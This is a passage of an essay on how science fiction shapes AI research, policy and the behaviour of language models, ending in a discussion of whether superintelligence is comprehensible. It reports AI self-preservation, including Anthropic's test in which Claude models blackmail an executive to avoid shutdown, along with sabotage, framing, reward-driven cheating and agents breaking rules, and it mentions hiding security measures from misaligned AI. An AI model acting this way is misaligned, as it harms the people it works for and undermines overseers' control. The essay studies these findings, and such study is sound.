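
Published papers are a better record than memory, though researchers don't always write down where an idea came from. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), Jordan, Mubin and colleagues searched for "science fiction" and its variants in 5,812 papers from the main proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, from 1982 to 2017. They found the terms in 83 papers, or 1.4%. In 31 of those, the mention was trivial, such as a film genre in a study of recommendations. Of the remaining 52, ten were about robots or AI.

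Only some of those mentions of science fiction describe an influence on the research itself. In 2008 one team wrote that *Dune*, in which ships travel by "folding space", had inspired their way of folding a large on-screen image to bring distant parts together. By contrast, a 2009 paper used HAL's refusal to open the doors in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in its title to tell readers that it was about disagreements between people and machines.

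The search probably missed some influence. It would not have found a paper that mentioned *The Terminator* without the words "science fiction", and Jordan and colleagues suspect that researchers acknowledge only a fraction of what inspires them. Of the 52 relevant papers, 37 dated from 2010 or later, but Jordan and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of papers the conference published each year.

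Jordan's doctoral dissertation, *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research* (2019), covers a wider range of computing. It examines 500 of the 1,647 publications found by searching for "science fiction" in the digital library of IEEE, an engineering organisation. Science fiction was a niche topic that appeared mostly in opinion pieces, usually as a source of inspiration. Researchers cited films more often than books.

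The SciFi-Benchmark of Sermanet and colleagues is an unusually open case of AI researchers taking a problem from fiction. Other writers infer fiction's influence from weaker evidence. In *Artificial intelligence and science fiction*, Michaud (2026) analyses about forty films and concludes that cinema drives innovation in AI, but the content of films can't show what engineers did after watching them.

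### *Minority Report* and the working prototype

A film can also create demand for something that researchers have already begun to build. In a 2010 article, David Kirby, who studies science in film, called the on-screen version a "diegetic prototype", meaning a prototype that exists within the story. An inventor demonstrating a real prototype has to account for its faults and explain why anyone would want it, whereas the device in a film works and the story includes people who need it.

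Kirby's idea fits Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* (2002), in which a policeman sorts through images on a huge display by moving his gloved hands. *A bridge between science fiction and science reality* (2011) recounts that Alex McDowell, who worked on the film's production, toured an MIT laboratory in 1999 looking for future technology and found an early version of this interface. John Underkoffler, an MIT researcher, then spent a year working on the film. In eWeek's *Collaborative User Interface From 'Minority Report' Is Here Today*, he says that the design drew on 15 years of work at MIT and that his team used the film as a "prototype for a real-world UI" (user interface).

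*The struggle to spread the Minority Report interface* (Boutin, 2011) reports that the public liked the film's interface so much that Underkoffler was able to fund a company. This is good evidence that a film can help an inventor raise money, but the interface's popularity on screen didn't lead to widespread use in offices. By 2014, MIT News reported, the company was selling a more modest system for conference rooms, controlled with a wand like the Nintendo Wii's.

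Even when researchers credit a film in print, someone still has to check whether the film or the research came first. A 2011 paper in Jordan and colleagues' collection described touchless gestures as largely "a notion developed in science fiction" and gave *Minority Report* as its example, but the filmmakers had taken the idea from a laboratory.

### Altman, Musk and the Torment Nexus

Spike Jonze's *Her* may have worked as a diegetic prototype for talking assistants. In May 2024, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that could hold a fluent spoken conversation, Sam Altman posted the word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voices the machine in the film, then said Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT and had contacted her agent again two days before the launch. OpenAI suspended a voice that many people thought sounded like hers. Altman said the company had cast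 another actress before approaching Johansson and had never meant to imitate her.

OpenAI's offer to Johansson suggests that *Her* influenced how the company wanted its product to sound, but it doesn't show that the film is why OpenAI built a talking assistant. Apple released Siri two years before the film came out, and a company that sells a chatbot has commercial reasons to make it speak.

The evidence about Elon Musk is weaker. Big Think reports that he named three of SpaceX's floating landing platforms after starships in Banks's novels, and he has called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Nautilus points out that Banks's utopia banishes billionaires and their influence to the most backward parts of the galaxy. The platform names show that Musk admires the books, but not that the books influenced how SpaceX lands its rockets. Musk has also warned about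 AI and founded an AI company, and his taste in novels doesn't explain either.

Critics often sum up their complaint with a joke that the writer Alex Blechman posted in 2021, in which a technology company announces that it has built the Torment Nexus, from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*. The novelist Charles Stross made the charge seriously in a 2023 talk, part of which appears in MetaFilter's *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (2023). He said that writers like him offer cautionary tales and that billionaires take them at face value. Willison quotes Stross as saying that the billionaires "mistook a dystopia for a road map".

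*The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) argues that the AI industry's leaders must be misreading dystopias, since otherwise it is hard to see how *The Terminator* or even *Her* could be something to aim for. Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, also asks why AI researchers keep joking nervously about creating Skynet.

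A nervous joke about Skynet sounds more like a worry than a plan. *Her* isn't clearly a warning, since its machine harms people only by leaving, so someone could want such an assistant without misunderstanding the film. Finn makes a stronger point when he notes that AI's advocates call it extremely dangerous while insisting that they must build it as fast as possible. But they could hold that position without having read any fiction, because a company that expects its rivals to build a dangerous machine may decide to build one first.

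HackerNoon's *The trouble with blaming sci-fi for Silicon Valley's obsessions* replies to Stross that hardly anyone in a supermarket talks about living on Mars, but his point was about a few very rich people. A better objection is that quoting a novel, or naming something after it, doesn't show that the novel caused anything. If executives have read a hundred novels between them, some of their products will resemble something in those novels by chance. Critics will notice these matches and ignore the fictional inventions that nobody tried to build.

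Interviews with people who design machines are more useful evidence than executives' posts. In *Science fiction in UK Advanced Air Mobility innovation* (2026), Mason-Wilkes reports on interviews with 22 people who work on drones and flying taxis in Britain. Some engineers responded to films much as Stross fears. They asked how they could build a device and gave little thought to whether they should. One enjoyed *Stealth*, although he called it "god awful". In the film, an AI meant to fly alongside human pilots goes rogue. He liked the concept, and his firm had a model of a drone designed to fly with human pilots.

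This comes closest to a real Torment Nexus, although the engineer did not say the film had given the firm the idea. Others in the industry read the same kind of fiction as a warning. A manager at another company cited *Blade Runner* as a future to avoid. An executive modelled a prototype on the cheerful cartoon *The Jetsons* because he feared that people would associate his aircraft with military drones. Mason-Wilkes points out that even people who took the warnings seriously responded by designing something nicer and seldom asked whether the public wanted it. Few of those interviewed were building AI, so the study can't show how common either attitude is at AI companies.

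### Reagan watches *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ's *War Games the film that inspired Reagan to take cybersecurity seriously*. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the most senior American officer, "Could something like this really happen?" According to the journalist Kaplan's (2016) history of cyber war, Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan, "the problem is much worse than you think."

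A series of memos and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer and telecommunications security. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls this one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington.

This story is better documented than most of its kind, with a dated screening, a question to a named general and a signed directive. It is still uncertain whether Reagan would have signed something similar without the film. The Defense Department had opened a computer security centre in 1981, so some officials already took the problem seriously. The film's writers had also consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had been warning about such break-ins since 1967. The film probably brought an existing expert warning to the president's attention,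 and may have led to a directive sooner than the experts could have alone.

*WarGames* is weaker evidence that fiction about AI changes what governments do. The film's AI can't tell a simulated war from a real one, but Reagan asked about people breaking into computers, and the directive was about security.

Before President Biden signed his 2023 executive order on AI, he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Biden may already have been worried, and Reed didn't name any part of the order that came from the film. Similarly, Vice President Vance has read *AI 2027*, but that doesn't show that it influenced any decision.

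### How campaigners used killer robots

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call the weapons "killer robots", so they seem likely to exploit fiction. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested how that label affects the public. Carpenter also studied the campaigners, interviewing leading advocates and observing important campaign events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016).

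Carpenter found that campaigners against autonomous weapons were more wary of fiction than their critics supposed. According to her article *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), journalists compared these weapons to science fiction long before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013. Early activists avoided the comparison because they thought it was an exaggeration. The campaign kept dystopian images out of its branding and based its case on human dignity, human control and the laws of war. Carpenter wrote in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that most of the references to science fiction came from the media and independent bloggers.

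Campaigners sometimes used fiction to get attention, but once they had it, they argued mostly from law and ethics. In February 2014, the campaign's website ran an article called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", and that May, Human Rights Watch, one of the campaign's leading members, published another called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Campaigners had also chosen the name "killer robots" to attract attention.

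Carpenter observed that jokes about science fiction could also make an angry argument less heated and remind people on opposite sides that they belonged to the same nerdy group. This might help negotiators keep talking, though it wouldn't help them decide what to agree on.

In May 2014, delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, where Carpenter photographed science fiction imagery on display. Reynolds (2023) cites research suggesting that such stories have directly influenced politics, partly by giving campaigners a narrative. Carpenter's observations suggest that science fiction influenced how people talked about the weapons, but they don't show that any government changed its position because of a film.

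### Documented links and anecdotes

Of the four kinds of influence, the use of fiction to explain work is by far the best documented, because it appears directly in papers, interviews and campaign material. A few cases also show fiction affecting a design or a research problem, including the image-folding technique from *Dune*, the *Jetsons* prototype and the SciFi-Benchmark. In policy, there is good evidence that *WarGames* prompted a president's question, but its effect on the final directive is less certain. Claims about careers depend almost entirely on people's memories. The idea that executives are building AI because they misread dystopias is still conjecture, supported by little more than names, jokes and posts.

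Historians could test more of these stories with private papers. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) uses the archives of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, to study how literature influenced his life and work. A similar study of today's AI leaders would need their early emails, design documents and meeting notes, most of which belong to their companies.

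## Whether stories about AI change how AI systems behave

Developers train language models on fiction, so stories can reach AI systems more directly than through the people who build them. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a finding that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Models also learn from web pages where people retell and argue about films.

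If a model learns how AIs behave partly from stories in which AIs lie and kill, those stories could help produce the behavior they warn against. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

### How a story could become behaviour

A language model has to learn what robots in stories tend to do in order to predict those stories well during pretraining. When developers later train it as an assistant, they usually tell it that it is an AI, and they shape how it acts in the situations they thought to include. In other situations, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI would act. If the pretraining text contains many stories about machines that resist being switched off, the model may resist too, even though nobody rewarded it for that.

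A model can also learn a behaviour from a description alone. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

Anthropic accidentally produced a similar effect while training Claude 4. It found that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from a research paper the company had published about Claude. Anthropic thought the model had probably learned the persona from transcripts posted online, and had to train the model further to remove it.

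Much of the early attention to this worry came from *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), by Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout. One of his examples used a method that estimates which training texts most influenced a particular answer. For an answer expressing a preference to keep running, the most influential text was a script featuring HAL 9000. But Bronson Schoen pointed out in the comments that the second most influential was a story about an exhausted man in the wild who expects to die of a snakebite. Removing every story about HAL from the training data would still leave many characters who don't want to die.

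Turner told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that models misbehave in ways that closely match what people had predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, they may have been correct, or researchers may mainly find what they are looking for.

### Models trained on different text about AI

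The cleanest way to test the hypothesis is to train several models that differ only in their training text about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, but each cost only about $35,000 to train from scratch. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

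One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text, and showed AIs misbehaving for one model and behaving well for the other.

The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action always had some benefit for the model, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect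 carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the researchers had given the models further training as assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text the model learned from | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered questions after further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
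| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents added in the last 9% | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned documents added in the last 1% | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had by far the clearest benefit. They cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, worked nearly as well on the held-out questions, and still made a large difference after further training. They also lowered the models' average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

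The evidence that bad examples do harm is less consistent. Adding misaligned documents throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but made no difference on the held-out questions. After further training, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train out, but they don't have a firm explanation.

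Even the rise to 51% is hard to interpret. Each question had two options, so random guessing would score 50%. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind. Their margins of error cover changes in question wording, but not the differences that might appear if they trained the same model twice.

When the researchers saved the misaligned documents for the end of pretraining, the rate rose to 67% or 74%, even though they used only a tenth as many. This effect did carry over to the held-out questions, and part of it survived further training, so later training does not always remove the effects of earlier documents. But in the most extreme version, misaligned documents made up half of the last billion tokens, whereas people's stories are scattered across the web. The result is more of a warning to developers, who often save higher-quality text for late in pretraining and should check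 how it portrays AI.

### How little of this was fiction

Filtering the pretraining text reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, but this is weak evidence that rogue-AI stories cause misalignment, because the filter removed much more than those stories. It took out 9.3% of the text, including any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models and documents that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". Only 32 of its 685 search terms named fictional machines like Skynet, and the terms that triggered it most often were technical ones such as "machine learning". One document it removed was a news report about a university discussion of military ethics.

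If a model was trained on almost no text about AI, its good behavior may come more from ignorance than from good values. Tice and colleagues point out that its training data contained few of the considerations in favor of a misaligned action. Similarly, a person who had never heard of insider trading might not realize they could profit from a tip.

The documents the researchers added included science fiction passages and film plots, but they weren't mainly fiction. They also included research papers, news articles and lecture transcripts, and the researchers didn't test the different forms separately. The researchers also tried adding two collections made up entirely of stories about good behaviour. One consisted of out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include AI companions, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a happy and steadfast AI friend. The other had nearly 29,000 stories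 about a virtuous being that the model was later told to play.

Both collections were much less effective than the documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest that novels spend most of their words on scenery, plot and other people, and that a small model may not generalize from kindness on a raft to a decision about its own shutdown. If so, an evil AI in a long novel might also influence a model less than a short article explaining why AIs will deceive their makers. The researchers didn't test this, but the possibility should worry people who write essays on AI risk more than it worries novelists.

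The study's models differ greatly from commercial ones. Their further training was much simpler than that used by the leading companies, and it left out reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of the companies' further training. Choosing between options A and B, as the study's models did, is also very different from carrying out a long task with access to someone's email.

### Claude and the blackmail test

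Anthropic has tested models in situations of that second kind. In its best-known test, a model handling email for an invented company learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose him. Models from several companies sometimes chose blackmail, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a summary for general readers, gives a rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. Other tests give models a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

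In the technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) consider three explanations for Claude 4's misbehaviour in tests. Safety training might have accidentally encouraged it, the behaviour might have spread from training on other skills, or safety training might have left a gap in which the model fell back on its pretraining. They favour the third explanation, because nearly all of the model's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the tests gave it tools and let it act. If safety training had been rewarding misbehaviour, more training should have increased it, but in a smaller model the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off.

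Kutasov and colleagues also changed the name of the AI in one of the sabotage scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when it was called something other than Claude, though it often misbehaved under its own name too. They think the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go, while the name "Claude" cues the character it learned in safety training. The result suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to a name, but it doesn't show where the behaviour under other names came from.

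The researchers generated 14 million tokens of stories, roughly as much text as a hundred novels, to change what the model expected of AIs. In the stories, an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have. None of the stories were about blackmail or anything else in the tests. A model trained on the stories and then on ordinary chats misbehaved significantly less than a model trained only on the chats.

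A larger collection, which combined stories with other documents about the constitution, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, but the whole fall can't be attributed to the stories. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to such documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of those stories showed a character setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers don't know whether this emphasis on mental health mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

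Other kinds of training also reduced misbehaviour. Training the model on examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Just three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well. These percentages average three tests, so they can't be compared directly with the fall in blackmail from 65% to 19%. Fiction is just one way to give a model reasons for behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour without giving reasons, by adding more varied instructions and unused tools to safety training.

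### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

The claim grew stronger as it was repeated. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. According to Leistner's *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts* (2026), Anthropic said on X that it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which covers essays and research papers as well as stories. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reported that the company had "traced" the behaviour to science fiction.

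Nobody had traced AI systems' behavior to science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues measured the effect of adding good stories, but not the effect of removing bad ones. Good stories could improve a model's behavior even if bad stories hadn't caused the problem, just as a painkiller can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of painkillers. To isolate the effect of science fiction, they would have had to pretrain a second large model on the same data minus the stories about rogue AI, give it the same later training, and run the same tests.

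A model could also have learned to blackmail from thrillers and court reports, which are full of people who do it, and a prompt that mentions both a secret affair and an imminent threat makes blackmail an obvious option. Or the model may have reasoned its way to blackmail from its goal. Models that chose blackmail often wrote that they had a goal and that shutdown would stop them from achieving it. Soares's broom has the same reason to avoid being switched off, even with no exposure to science fiction. A science fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article argued that AIs behave badly both in stories and in reality because it serves their goals.

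Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, since blaming the internet is more comfortable than blaming its own training. However, Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the rest of the post on X, in which the company admits that later training "wasn't making it better".

According to Anthropic, no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards has blackmailed anyone in this test. Haiku 4.5's result is less impressive because the company had trained it on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had the same kind of training and almost never chose blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike those it was trained on. Anthropic didn't train the later models on scenarios like the test, so their scores are better evidence that the new methods work.

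Good stories can't fix every kind of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Many of OpenAI's agents in the 2026 incidents broke rules to finish a task, which looks more like the result of such rewards than an imitation of HAL.

### Learning from human characters

A model may also learn from characters who aren't machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports experiments that further trained two existing models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, on short stories about people. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of them (1.7%), the person asking turns rude, and the adviser responds with friendly-sounding but subtly harmful advice.

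The researchers then had an automated tester ask the model for advice on new subjects, such as medicine and home safety. When the tester insulted it partway through, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations. It never did so when the tester stayed polite. In one conversation, a model trained on such stories first gave safe advice about an electrical breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing it after the tester was rude. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice 0.9% of the time when the tester was rude.

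Models also picked up preferences that the characters never stated. In one set of stories, advisers gave good help with spreadsheets, but their body language showed they disliked the work. A model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

Some characters had more influence than others. In another experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After reading both kinds of story, the assistant was more likely to bring up bees than crows. A model picks up more habits from characters who resemble the role it is playing, which the researchers call the affinity effect. When they told a model to be unhelpful and dismissive, it picked up more from the dismissive characters. They used the same method to show that the assistant picks up more from characters who went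 to Yale or Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters who went to less prestigious universities.

If the affinity effect also holds in pretraining, characters who resemble a helpful assistant may influence models more than the most frightening machines do. HAL, who is polite, competent and eager to be useful until it turns on the crew, fits that description much better than the Terminator. A loyal human adviser who betrays a rude employer might matter more than either, and a filter for stories about AI would miss that character. The researchers didn't test any of this. They trained finished models on small collections of very short stories that repeated the same pattern, which is much more concentrated exposure than a model gets from a library.

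The setting of a task can affect a model's behaviour too. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three text games with the same structure but different plots: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a stolen diamond. In each game, the model could read documents, talk to people, run tests or move around. They also gave the model one of ten personalities, such as "methodical" or "prefers conversation", and ran 1,890 sessions with three models.

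Models talked most in the disease game, read most in the computer game and ran the most tests in the diamond game. The plot explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in these choices as the personality did. In the disease game, two of the three models did worse when they talked more, and the same was true of testing in the diamond game.

Wang and colleagues call these habits narrative priors and think they come from pretraining on text in which doctors consult patients and detectives examine evidence. They infer this from the pattern and didn't vary the pretraining text, so later training could also have contributed. Their games don't involve rogue AI, but they make it more believable that a model would respond to an email about an affair and a shutdown as if it were a scene from a thriller.

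### Should people write less about rogue AI?

Published warnings about AI add to the text that future models learn from. For this reason, some critics have told the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, to stop publishing such warnings. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, calls one more story "a drop in the ocean".

A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, or roughly one part in four million of the text that Tice and colleagues used to train each small model. The misaligned documents they added throughout training were equal to about 42,000 such novels, and the result was an ambiguous rise of six points. By contrast, the 100 harmful stories in *Story Imprinting* together are no longer than one such novel. They had a large effect because the researchers concentrated them in a small final round of training, which a novelist cannot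 do.

All the stories together could still affect how AI systems behave, even if no single one does. However, the AI Futures Project argues that later training has much more influence than pretraining. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which a model read invented documents saying that Claude constantly cheats on tasks to get a higher score. The model then cheated more, but ordinary later training removed most of the effect.

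A reader replied that a model might still fall back on characters from pretraining when it meets something its later training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues came to favour that explanation for the blackmail. But Anthropic fixed the problem with better training, without asking anyone to stop writing stories about AI. This gives both sides some support.

The AI Futures Project says that if the problem turns out to be serious, companies should clean up their training data instead of asking people to keep quiet. They could filter out stories about rogue AI, label them as bad examples, or add stories and documents about AIs that behave well. Filtering is expensive and removes useful knowledge. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than filtering, and that filtering brought little extra benefit once they had added those examples.

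Turner agrees that writers aren't the ones who should change. When Turner published his essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked him to say clearly that people should stay free to discuss how AI could go wrong. Turner first objected that this was too defensive, but then added a note telling readers to intervene on AI training, "not on human conversations".

Martin Randall also argued, in the comments on TurnTrout's essay, that silence about misaligned AI would help only if the rest of human writing were safe to train on. If it isn't, people need to know about the danger, so somebody has to write about it. Even if it is, it was too late to keep such stories out of the record once *2001* came out. This is a good argument against silence, but it treats the danger as all or nothing. More text about rogue AI could strengthen a bad pattern that was already there.

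Researchers who publish transcripts of real models misbehaving have more reason to be careful than novelists do. Claude 4 took on a persona from this kind of material, and a later Claude can recognise its own name in it. Such papers may also describe how developers catch misbehaviour. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that companies should filter out discussions of security measures, so that a misaligned AI would have to work out for itself how to get past them. Another commenter on Turner's essay suggested that websites carrying such material block the programs that collect training text. People could still read the papers, but the block works only if the companies respect it.

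The AI Futures Project's last reply is that nobody should switch on a superintelligence whose behaviour depends on what people happened to write. The group compares this to being locked in a self-driving car that takes its destination from all human text, and begging people never to mention Death Valley. It is right that a superintelligence would need better safeguards than that. But companies already run less capable systems whose behaviour they can't fully control, and training those systems on a few million tokens of stories about a decent machine is an inexpensive precaution.

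## Whether a superintelligent mind would be beyond human understanding

Calling a machine incomprehensible can mean that we couldn't predict what it would do, couldn't follow its reasons, couldn't check its results, or couldn't know its aims. Vinge's image of a wall across the future is mainly about prediction. In Lem's *Solaris*, the ocean baffles visitors because they can't tell what it wants, or whether it wants anything. Descriptions of AI as godlike conflate these claims, though one can be true of a machine without the others.

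| Case | Can we predict what it will do? | Can we follow its reasons? | Can we check the result? | Do we know its aim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A poker champion who bluffs | No | Yes, if the champion explains | Yes | Yes |
| A chess program far stronger than its opponent | Not reliably | Partly | Yes, at checkmate | Yes |
| An AI's plan for a country's economy over fifty years | No | Perhaps | Not for decades | Not for certain |
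| A polite chatbot in a safety test | Usually | Usually | Usually | Not for certain |

A machine's aims can be hard to discover even if it is fairly simple, such as a chatbot no cleverer than the people testing it. A brilliant machine that only plays chess can still have an aim that is easy to state.

### Losing to a better chess player

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reference page on AI alignment, points out that anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they couldn't have known all its moves in advance.

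They did know it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named for this state of mind, in which we become less able to predict a program's exact actions as its ability grows, but more confident of the outcome.

The chess rating system makes such forecasts with a formula. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 400 points gives about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The formula uses only the ratings, so applying it requires no knowledge of how to play chess.

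You can expect to lose to a champion whose moves you can't predict because you know that a skilled process aimed at winning chose them. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* contrasts this with an opponent who picks random moves that look reasonable to you. You couldn't predict those moves any better than the champion's, but you would have no reason to expect to lose.

People can sometimes predict what a mind will do even when they can't follow its reasons. The argument about Deep Blue applies only to someone who predicts every move unaided. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture after losing a queen. Someone with a copy of a chess program can run it to see its likely next move without understanding why the move is good.

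Predicting an outcome from ability also requires knowing the goal. In losing chess, players try to get rid of all their pieces, so a strong program will give away its queen when that helps. An observer who thought it was playing ordinary chess would confidently predict the wrong result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence with a strong chess player, but nobody knows what goal their imagined AI would have. They therefore also need the premise that almost any goal would lead it to take things people need to survive.

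Even a correct prediction that an AI will achieve its goal doesn't cover the side effects. You can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing whether you will still have your queen at the end. In Russell's example of the acidic oceans, someone could correctly predict that the AI would reduce the acid without foreseeing that it would use up the oxygen.

A hostile superintelligence would be hard to prepare for, because its opponents might expect it to succeed without knowing which attack to guard against. Designers have a related problem. According to Arbital, people who build a machine cleverer than themselves have to approve the design without knowing each action it will take, so they need general reasons to trust it.

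### Whether any idea is closed to us

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans could in principle understand any mind. He calls humans "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be understood. His argument rests partly on Turing's 1936 description of a simple machine that, given enough time and memory, can carry out any computation that any other computer can. If thinking is computation, a superintelligence would differ from us only in speed and memory, and people can use machines to get more of both. Vinge's comparison with a dog then fails, because dogs, unlike people, don't create explanations at all.

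But a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. With enough paper, someone could work through every step of a chess program's search and still not see why its move was good. Deutsch also has to assume that people can invent whatever concepts would make sense of the steps. There are many examples of this in the history of science, but they don't prove that people always can.

The condition "given enough time" matters even more. Suppose an AI reaches a decision in 10¹⁵ elementary steps, which a large computer can do in a moment. A person retracing those steps at one per second would need about 32 million years.

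In a 1989 paper, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. He argued that human minds are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. Noam Chomsky, who holds a similar view, gives the example of a rat that can learn many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime number.

It is hard to tell a problem that humans can never solve from one they haven't solved yet. People once had no idea what stars are made of, and they could easily have concluded that they would never be able to find out. Notation also helps people get past some apparent limits. Nobody can picture a space with ten dimensions, but students calculate distances in one by adding up ten squares instead of three. These examples don't prove that people can overcome every limit, so McGinn could still be right about some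 ideas.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that advanced AI must be partly unexplainable. A complete account of a decision would include the whole system, which nobody could take in, and any shorter account would leave something out and so not be fully accurate. He adds that people wouldn't understand some of the accurate explanations an AI could give. The size of current models supports his argument, since reading a trillion parameters at one a second would take nearly 32,000 years.

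An explanation can leave out almost everything and still be true. "The bridge fell because a bolt rusted through" omits nearly every fact about the bridge, yet engineers can use it to decide what to fix. Yampolskiy's argument holds only when no short explanation captures what mattered.

Some AI decisions probably have no short explanation. Most long strings of ones and zeros have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. At most one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. An AI's decision about a loan might similarly depend on 100,000 small factors, none of which matters much alone. But a purposeful decision is less random than a typical string, so this doesn't show that most important decisions would lack a short explanation.

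The three views differ less in practice than they seem to. An official who has to approve an AI's plan within a week can't use an idea that takes fifty years to learn, even if Deutsch is right that people could learn it. Someone who reads 50 pages an hour, full time, can read about five million pages in a fifty-year career. At that pace, no individual could finish a ten-million-page explanation in a career, even if humanity could in principle understand it.

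### A counterexample that anyone can check

People can often check an answer they could never have found. It takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a moment to confirm that 83 and 97 do. In July 2026 an AI helped produce a far harder example.

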